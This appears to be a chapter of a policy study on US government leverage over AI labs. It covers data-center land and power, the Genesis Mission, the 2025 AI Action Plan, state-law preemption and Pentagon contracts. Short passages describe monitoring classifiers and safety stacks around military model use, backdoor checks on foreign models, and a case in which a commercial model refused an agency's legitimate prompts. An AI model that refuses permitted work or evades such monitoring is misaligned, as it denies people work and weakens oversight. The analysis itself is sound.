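The government may end up owning the gas plant that supplies the Portsmouth campus. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal, and the two countries agreed that the American president would choose the projects. About $33 billion of this is for the 9.2-gigawatt Portsmouth plant. Latitude Media reports that the US government will own it. SB Energy's filing says only that the company does not expect to own or operate the plant and that another SoftBank affiliate is developing it.

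Federal ownership would fit a wider pattern of government plans to own power plants. E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* describes gas plants in Texas and Pennsylvania that Japan and the United States would own jointly. Bloomberg's *US to Own Nuclear Reactors Paid for by Japan Investment Fund* (2025) reports that an Energy Department official said in November 2025 that the government planned to buy and own up to ten large nuclear reactors, which Japanese money could pay for.

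A government that owned a data center's main power supply would have more influence over it than a landlord with 189 acres. How much more depends on the supply contract and on whether the campus could draw enough power from the regional grid, which is already short of capacity. This influence is hypothetical for now. In its September filing, SB Energy said nobody had yet financed, built or contracted for the gas plant, and Inside Climate News' *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* questions whether a plant that size is feasible.

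### The Genesis Mission

The government can also offer things that AI labs can't easily buy, chiefly scientific data and people who know how to run unusual experiments. On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order requires the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories on a single platform. Researchers are to train scientific models on the data, then use AI agents to propose hypotheses, run simulations and direct automated laboratories. They would use the results of each experiment to improve the models.

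The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify its computing resources, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one challenge, all subject to available funding. It also called for rules on who owns inventions, how to protect trade secrets and how to vet users, since companies would be working alongside staff who handle sensitive data.

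In December the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. These are statements of intent that leave the details to later contracts. OpenAI's memorandum set up a framework for sharing information and discussing further projects. Google DeepMind offered the laboratories early access to its AI co-scientist, a system that generates research hypotheses. Anthropic offered Claude and a team of engineers.

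The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project more in ambition than in structure, since the Genesis order gives the Energy Department no authority to direct the labs' own training runs. The mission is closer to a weak form of fusion. A lab that left would lose access to some data and some scientific prestige, and the department could turn to another of the 24.

### How much computing power the government owns

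The government needs partners partly because it owns little AI computing power. The Energy Department's three largest machines in operation at the end of 2025 give a rough idea of how much it has. AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that most labs were buying in 2023. The conversion below uses the published number of processors in each machine and the manufacturers' peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI training.

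| Machine | Processors | Speed relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, California | 44,544 | 0.99 | 44,000 |
| Aurora, Illinois | 63,744 | 0.85 | 54,000 |
| Frontier, Tennessee | 37,888 | 0.39 | 15,000 |
| Total | | | 113,000 |

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, most of them held by a few large American companies. The three federal machines make up about 0.75 percent of that total (113,000 ÷ 15,000,000). Together they roughly match the cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI switched on in Memphis in 2024.

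The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site alone will hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, or 45 times the federal total (5,104,000 ÷ 113,000). In October 2025 the government announced two more systems, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which Nvidia and Oracle would help build. Together they would have 110,000 newer chips, each equal to about 2.5 H100s. That would add 275,000 H100-equivalents and bring the federal total to 388,000, about one-thirteenth of the projection for New Mexico.

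These figures leave out classified computers, smaller federal machines and the capacity that agencies rent from cloud companies. They also understate how useful the federal machines are for their main work, such as simulating nuclear weapons, which needs more precise arithmetic than AI does. Even if the true federal total were several times higher, the government could not match the leading labs with its own equipment. To build the most capable model itself, it would have to rent or take the companies' data centers.

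During the backstop dispute, Altman wrote that governments might take a third approach and build and own their own AI infrastructure. He thought a national reserve of computing power made sense. The AI Action Plan had already touched on the narrower question of access to private computing in an emergency.

### Whether federal help gives Washington a hold

Permits also give federal officials leverage over projects on private land, since an administration that can speed up a project can probably slow it down too. SB Energy asked for federal help in managing an Army Corps of Engineers permit for the private land beside Portsmouth. The project has FAST-41 status, which puts all the agencies involved on one timetable.

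Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* describes another power the federal government has as a landlord, which is to get tenants to give up their leases. Between March and July 2026, the Interior Department paid four groups of wind developers about $2.7 billion to give up nine offshore leases. Seven states have sued, arguing that the payments were illegal. Offshore leases come with a legal formula for compensation when the government cancels them, but the Energy Department's data center leases rest partly on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that has no such formula. A later administration that disliked data centers, or a particular lab, might try to take the land back.

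This danger is real but easy to overstate. The wind developers agreed to leave in return for large sums and were not evicted. Even without a set formula for compensation, a company could seek it by suing for breach of the lease or for the taking of its property. At Portsmouth, SB Energy and perhaps Nvidia would bear the first losses. OpenAI would owe no rent on unfinished buildings, but it would lose computing power it had planned on and might struggle to replace it quickly.

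For now, the evidence that governments are competing to help is stronger. Washington supplies land and faster permits, and gets private money for cleaning up its old nuclear sites. Local officials are making offers too. Terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November would exempt the Portsmouth data center buildings from property tax for 15 years, in exchange for payments of $1.5 billion if the company builds all 17. The federal conditions disclosed so far cover electricity bills, cleanup and jobs, and Trump dropped Biden's condition about evaluating models. A lab can also do without federal land, as OpenAI's sites in Texas and New Mexico show, though it will still need some permits.

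Even so, the companies act as though politics could hurt them. Two days after the November 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI made new promises about its data centers, reported alongside its AI policy proposals in Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reports that the company also moved quickly to calm fears that the change of power in Congress would slow the industry. OpenAI's Portsmouth lease, signed under a friendly administration, will last through at least five presidential elections.

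## The 2025 AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the day he signed the permitting order for data centers, President Trump released the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the broadest statement of his AI policy. He had asked for the plan three days after taking office, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave his advisers 180 days to work out how to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It also ordered the review of Biden's AI policies and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The order itself removed few requirements on the labs, because Trump had already ended the reporting requirement.

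### The three pillars

The plan is a list of tasks for federal agencies. It isn't a law, it provides no money, and no lab has to obey it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington research institute, counts 103 recommendations in three pillars. The innovation pillar covers regulation, research and the government's use of AI. The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and security. The diplomacy and security pillar covers exports, export controls and tests of models for dangers to national security.

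Each pillar includes some measures that reduce government control over AI companies and others that increase it. The table sorts the main measures by effect, using the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Pillar | Removes rules | Gives the state new capacity | Ties the state and companies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Repeal federal rules that hinder AI; revisit old Federal Trade Commission cases; keep money from states with burdensome AI laws | Research on how models work and how to control them; intelligence on foreign AI projects | Priority for the Pentagon on private computers in an emergency; purchases only of "objective" models; help for labs against spies |
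| Infrastructure | Lighter environmental review | Standards for high-security data centers; a center for sharing warnings about AI security threats | Federal land for private data centers |
| Diplomacy and security | Oppose burdensome rules in international bodies | Stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including checks on where chips are | Tests of models together with their developers; export packages that officials select and help to finance |

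Almost all the orders in the plan are addressed to agencies. When an order involves labs, agencies are to "collaborate" or "partner" with them. In a passage on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the White House explicitly affirmed labs' autonomy, writing that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer."

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The plan gave much of the work on model testing to CAISI, which had been called the AI Safety Institute until seven weeks earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on June 3 in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

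The parts that mattered most to a lab stayed the same. CAISI remained inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. It would still test models under voluntary agreements and serve as industry's main point of contact in government, the role NSM-25 had given its predecessor.

The institute's focus narrowed to fewer kinds of harm. According to the news report *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, its last draft guidelines under Biden had covered biological weapons but also more common kinds of harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. His examples did not include models that carry out harmful acts on their own, which Biden had wanted the institute to test for. CAISI also got two jobs that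 were more nationalist, looking for backdoors and covert influence in adversaries' AI systems and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

People disagreed at the time about how much this changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading better fits the testing of American frontier models, since a lab that handed over a model in July 2025 still dealt with the same body on the same voluntary terms, while Carvao's fits the government's stated purpose. The Action Plan went further in the direction Carvao described by telling NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

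The plan also gave CAISI a larger program, evaluating frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and weapons. The government was to recruit leading AI researchers for the evaluations. The White House reasoned that American models were ahead, so foreign adversaries would soon have models with the same dangers. As under NSM-25, a lab could still release its model after a bad result.

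By August 2026, CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also published a preliminary study, conducted with its British counterpart, of the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center takes these publications as proof of a working evaluation service but found no public sign of how other agencies use the results.

### Wartime computing and secure data centers

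The plan directs the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies and other owners of computing equipment that would guarantee the military priority access in a national emergency. Since the government owns little AI computing power, it would depend on these companies in a major war.

The Defense Production Act already lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. An agreement made in peacetime would settle questions that officials and companies would otherwise argue about in a crisis, such as how much capacity the military gets, at what price, and whose work stops to make room. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a close precedent. Airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies in return for the chance to compete for its peacetime business. The Pentagon called on them in 2021 to move people evacuated from Afghanistan.

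A computing reserve of this kind would be a fairly pure form of fusion, though the labs might have little part in negotiating it, since most of them rent at least some of their computers. A lab could lose capacity in an emergency because the company it rents from had signed an agreement with the Pentagon. How far the idea has progressed is hard to know, because such agreements may well be secret.

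On security, the White House asked the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST to write technical standards for data centers that handle military and intelligence work. The data centers should be able to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors." By August 2026, NIST had produced a first draft that analyzed threats to AI data centers and made basic recommendations. Companies will probably have to meet the final standard to get classified work, but they can ignore it if they don't want that work.

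The plan called for the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help labs guard against hackers and disloyal employees, but it did not require labs to protect their model weights to any particular standard. The administration apparently shared Aschenbrenner's worry about leaks to China but left the labs in charge of preventing them.

### The order against "woke AI"

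Trump also signed an order on federal AI purchasing on July 23, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies may buy a large language model only if it meets two principles. Under "truth-seeking," the model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality," its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of ideological bias is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it cites an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers.

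Federal contracts must include these principles. If a vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. Removal could be expensive if the agency has built its work around the model. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle through disclosure, for instance by showing the agency the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Agencies should avoid asking for the weights where practicable. The budget office was to make exceptions for national security systems, and it issued its guidance that December.

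Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that Trump's orders politicized AI, and contrasted this one with Biden's concern that AI would deepen discrimination. The criticism has some force because "neutral" has no agreed technical meaning, so the official who buys the model decides what counts as neutral. The order itself says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace." Trump was less careful at the signing, where he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

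A lab usually sells much the same model to everyone, so a condition from one large customer can change what the public gets. This is still a weak form of control, because disclosure takes little effort and a lab that objects loses only its federal sales.

### The withdrawal of the AI diffusion rule

The labs gained more from the decision, two months before the plan, to drop the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. The rule, issued in that administration's last week, would have required a license to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to the law firm Steptoe, it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, explains that these controls applied to certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights. A lab that wanted to run its best model in a foreign data center might have had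 to ask the Commerce Department first.

Commerce abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but gave no date for either.

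Dropping the rule removed a direct government power over where labs could put their models. The law behind that power remained, and in June 2026 Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The administration still supported some export controls. On the day it dropped the rule, it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models. The Action Plan then called for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

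### The campaign against state AI laws

States can also restrict the labs. They enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to a tracking firm that S&P Global cites. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed to withhold AI-related federal money from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving alone "prudent laws" that did not restrict innovation too much. It had few stronger options after the Senate voted 99 to 1, three weeks earlier, against a moratorium on state AI laws.

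Trump tried again on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set several agencies to work:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make the states on it ineligible for part of a $42.45 billion broadband program. The money at stake was what remained after paying for the networks themselves, or roughly half the total.
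- Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when federal law against deceiving consumers overrides a state law that makes models alter truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, within 90 days of the publication of Commerce's list.

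The order also called for a bill to override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. LawAI expected the task force to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations, and judges would have to accept those arguments one law at a time. The administration also moved slowly. The Justice Department formed its task force on January 9, 2026, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the other agencies missed their March 11 deadlines. Commerce still had not published its list in late June, according to WLF (2026), a commentary from a free-market legal foundation, so the communications commission could not start. In September, senators from both parties were pressing Commerce to explain how states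 could use the leftover broadband money, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that further guidance was not expected soon.

The campaign's one clear success came in Colorado, where xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to stop a state law against "algorithmic discrimination," which means unfair treatment of protected groups by AI systems. The company argued that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado agreed to pause enforcement the same day. The law was the only one that Trump had singled out in his order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins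 xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On May 14, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lab and the federal government had acted together against a state, but they did so to remove a rule on labs.

The FTC's contribution could eventually be used against the labs. On July 1, 2026, it asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law overrides measures like Colorado's where they conflict. The draft treats the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems as a possible deception of consumers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government was making itself the arbiter of truth. If courts accepted this theory, the commission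 could presumably use it against a lab whose commercial model gave answers that officials considered distorted. The government would then be regulating AI in the private market, which Trump said in the "woke AI" order he was hesitant to do.

Only Congress can override state AI laws broadly, and it had not done so by the end of November 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state regulation of model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California and New York passed laws on these subjects for frontier developers in 2025. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws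 survive. From January, the bill will need to pass a House with a Democratic majority.

If Washington strikes down the state AI laws without replacing them, the labs gain freedom, but if Congress writes its own rules, power moves from the states to the federal government. Neither has happened on a large scale. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, and suggested that federal pressure might have reduced the number of states acting without much reducing the number of laws. The labs don't all want the same thing. xAI challenged state laws in court, whereas Anthropic argued that any federal override should be narrow.

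### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

As of August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center judged seven of the 103 recommendations complete, 54 partly carried out, nine in progress and 33 impossible to verify from public records. Its standard for "complete" is modest, requiring that an agency has produced a public administrative output, such as a program or guidance document.

Agencies made the most progress where they could act alone. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, gave agencies a set of tools and negotiated deals for buying commercial AI. A research program shared computing power with more than 600 teams. The Energy Department chose federal sites for data centers, and two data center projects received coordinated permitting.

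Progress was slower where the government needed money, construction or other parties' consent. The Commerce Department's export program is meant to sell foreign countries a full set of American chips, models and software. The department received 78 applications but had not publicly named any winners. The audit found no completed data centers or new electricity attributable to the plan. The government had not created the proposed market in which startups could buy computing time the way traders buy commodities. It also had not set up the stronger enforcement the plan proposed to ensure that DNA suppliers check for dangerous orders.

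The plan's approach to dangerous models was based on the assumption that a civilian body would test them by agreement and that developers would decide on release. In 2026 the administration turned toward review before release. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) credited the plan with foresight about national security but found that the White House's response had "veered from that policy document," which unsettled the market.

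### Deregulation or industrial policy?

The AI Action Plan was presented as a way to free private companies from "bureaucratic red tape." In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that its priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Only the first of these is deregulation in the usual sense. In the White House (2025) announcement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the plan set clear goals for the government to ensure that the world kept running on American technology.

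Others saw industrial policy, in which the state chooses an industry and helps it grow. The Wilson Center praises the plan as a "full-stack industrial and diplomatic strategy." Critics of industrial policy worry about favoritism, because officials who choose export packages and tenants for federal land also choose which companies to leave out. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, told Axios in April 2026 that the administration's rhetoric was strongly deregulatory but "that doesn't tell the whole story."

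Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to different parts of the plan. The administration deregulated where rules limited what companies could build or sell, and used industrial policy where companies wanted land, power or foreign customers. Businesses liked the combination. In a collection of reactions kept by the American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, praised the plan for both "removing roadblocks" and "aiding adoption."

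In 2025 the government attached few demands to the help it gave companies, so its industrial policy gave it much less control than it could have. Companies that wanted a place in an export package had to meet American security requirements, data centers had to avoid equipment from foreign adversaries, and labs that sold to agencies had to accept the neutrality terms. None of these conditions gave officials a say in which models a lab trained or when it released them.

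## Pentagon contracts with the leading AI labs

In 2025 the Pentagon was a small customer of the labs and accepted their rules on how it could use their models. By mid-2026 it wanted every supplier to let it use AI for anything the law allows.

### Four pilots worth up to $200 million each

The Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement in June 2025 and announced matching ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. All four were prototype "other transaction agreements," which let the military pay a company to build and test something new without following most of the usual purchasing rules. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can often order production from the same company without another competition, so a prototype agreement can be worth more to a lab than the amount it pays.

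The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. The public descriptions are not much more specific. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) uses the same sentence about prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" to describe the work of Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase, apparently xAI's contracting name. (The Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) OpenAI gave a few examples for its pilot, including health care for military families, data on purchasing and cyber defense.

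At signing, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each lab, or 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a procurement record last updated in March 2026, shows that officials later extended OpenAI's pilot by a year, to June 2027, and raised its value by one dollar. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* shows that US Cyber Command placed a larger order with OpenAI in October 2025, for $3.5 million of training on its AI platform.

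### Models for a dollar, and GenAI.mil

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for the labs' products. On August 6, 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency. According to GSA, Anthropic matched the price six days later and included Congress and the courts in its offer. GSA then announced that Google would charge $0.47. In September, xAI offered $0.42, which GSA called the lowest price to date.

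The labs presumably expected agencies to get used to the products and pay more for them later. OpenAI's offer has already moved in that direction. From October 2026, agencies pay for what they use at half the normal price, under a 27-month agreement with no minimum order. GSA estimates that its AI deals, including those with other suppliers, have saved about $1.4 billion. That is more than the combined ceilings of the four Pentagon contracts, although agencies would probably have bought far less at full price.

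On December 9, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a military website where soldiers and civilian staff can use commercial AI models for writing, research and similar work. It started with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Hegseth told staff to make AI part of their routine "every single day."

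Use of the site grew quickly. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department had 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million by the end of August, or about 57 percent of a workforce of 3 million. These figures count everyone who has used the site, however rarely. In May, the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. Even 100 million prompts would come to about 77 per user, or one every two days. A department that uses AI this lightly could probably do without any one model on the site, though some offices surely rely on AI much more than others.

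| Lab | Pentagon pilot | Civilian price per agency in 2025 | Joined GenAI.mil | In the May 2026 classified agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2025 | $1 | No | No |
| Google | July 2025 | $0.47 | December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | $1 | August 2026 | Yes |
| xAI | July 2025 | $0.42 | August 2026 | Yes, as part of SpaceX |

### How a usage policy binds the military

A lab's usage policy binds the military only because the military agrees to it in a contract. When OpenAI won its pilot in June 2025, it said the Pentagon would have to comply with the company's policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

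The fullest public account of how this worked is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which concerns Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

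Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two prohibitions. Its commercial models have safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the equivalent safeguard only recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the scores, and they had no effect on the model. Anthropic also could not directly see what the Pentagon was doing. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit." If the military had violated it, Anthropic would first have had to find out, perhaps from a whistleblower or the press, and then end the contract or sue.

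A model's training can restrict a customer more directly. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. A refusal takes effect immediately, without legal action, but a model can also refuse legitimate work that its developer never meant to forbid.

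### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

In a strategy memorandum published by the Department of War (2026), Hegseth set out to end the labs' contractual limits. He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if the lab's own policy forbids it. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

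The rest of the memorandum shows why Hegseth wanted this. He ordered seven fast-moving projects, including one to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." He told officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and to make a supplier's ability to do this a main purchasing criterion. A new board would meet monthly to waive any internal requirement that slowed the work, unless a statute imposed it. Hegseth accepted that some models would not behave exactly as intended, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Deployment has been slower in practice. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) reported the Pentagon's February announcement that ChatGPT would join the platform, but staff had to wait until the end of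 August.

There is a good argument for the clause. Lockheed doesn't choose the Air Force's targets, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI lab. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't object halfway through an operation. But a lab may know better than its customer where a general-purpose model is likely to fail, and the law permits more than the word "lawful" suggests. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department also regularly buys commercial data that includes personal information about Americans, and AI could search that data on a scale that was impractical when Congress wrote the surveillance laws.

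Some limits on military AI are only department policy. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A defense secretary could rewrite it without asking Congress. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide, at least at first, whether a use is legal, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to challenge their decisions.

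Civilian purchasing officials tried something similar and partly retreated. A draft clause from March 2026 would have given agencies a license to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose." It would also have barred models from refusing work because of their developers' discretionary policies, according to the law firm Baker Botts. That would have affected how the labs train their models, as well as the terms of the contract. By June the proposal no longer included the lawful-purpose license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

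### OpenAI's contract for classified work

Anthropic refused to drop its last two prohibitions, which led to a public break with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work the same day. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman had told staff that afternoon that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack," a layered system of controls around the model.

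OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from the contract. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes," which is essentially Hegseth's clause. OpenAI nevertheless says that it kept three limits:

- no mass surveillance inside the United States
- no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons
- no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system

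These limits are narrower in the published wording. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," so the contract forbids little beyond what the Pentagon's own rules already forbid. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, and that later changes would not loosen it. The extracts only partly support this. They cite the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the wording that limits autonomous weapons has no date.

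OpenAI strengthened the contract's limits on surveillance on March 2, after publishing the first version. The amended contract rules out deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial suppliers. That is stricter than "any lawful use," because buying such data is often legal. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow the military to collect information about Americans while watching someone else.

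OpenAI relies more on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, and the company has full discretion over the safety stack, including classifiers that check prompts and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI accepted looser contract wording than Anthropic did, but it can monitor and block uses, whereas Anthropic had no way to enforce its terms. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow. That is true of a drone that must work without a connection, but a cloud model could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected.

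The extracts don't make clear what happens if OpenAI's system blocks an operation that the Pentagon considers lawful. The company could cite its discretion over the safety stack, and the Pentagon could cite its right to all lawful uses. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but after what happened to Anthropic, any lab would hesitate to do so.

### The agreements of May 2026

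xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems a few days before OpenAI's deal. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. They were SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a startup called Reflection. All eight would supply AI to the military's classified networks for "lawful operational use."

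Google's participation shows how much the labs' stance on military work had changed. In 2018 Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after its employees protested, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

The Pentagon has not published the contract terms. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had agreed to the same language, whether OpenAI's February terms still applied, and why he had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether Google or xAI kept any technical control comparable to OpenAI's.

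The Pentagon says that having several suppliers protects it against "vendor lock," meaning reliance on a company that is hard to replace. Having several suppliers also makes each lab's refusal less effective, because the military can turn to a competitor that has already agreed.

### People who move between the labs and the military

On June 13, 2025, three days before OpenAI's pilot began, the Army also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the military software company Palantir. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army part time on adopting new technology.

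Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA and Cyber Command, moved in the other direction when he joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. The classified contract places OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers with the military. The Pentagon also planned a working group of labs, cloud companies and its own officials to discuss new capabilities and privacy.

An officer's commission gives the Army no authority over the officer's employer. Weil could not order OpenAI to build something just because a general wanted it, and conflict-of-interest law generally keeps officials out of decisions that affect their own companies' finances. These ties are more likely to change what each side knows and takes for granted. An executive who helps the Army plan its use of AI learns what it will want to buy, and may come to see military requests as normal. Officials who expect to work for a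 lab may treat it more leniently.

### How much the money matters

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on each lab over two years, the two together would have received $200 million a year, or 0.2 percent of that revenue. The initial commitments of about $2 million per lab, spread over the same period, would come to 0.002 percent. By comparison, Lockheed Martin gets around 70 percent of its sales from the US government.

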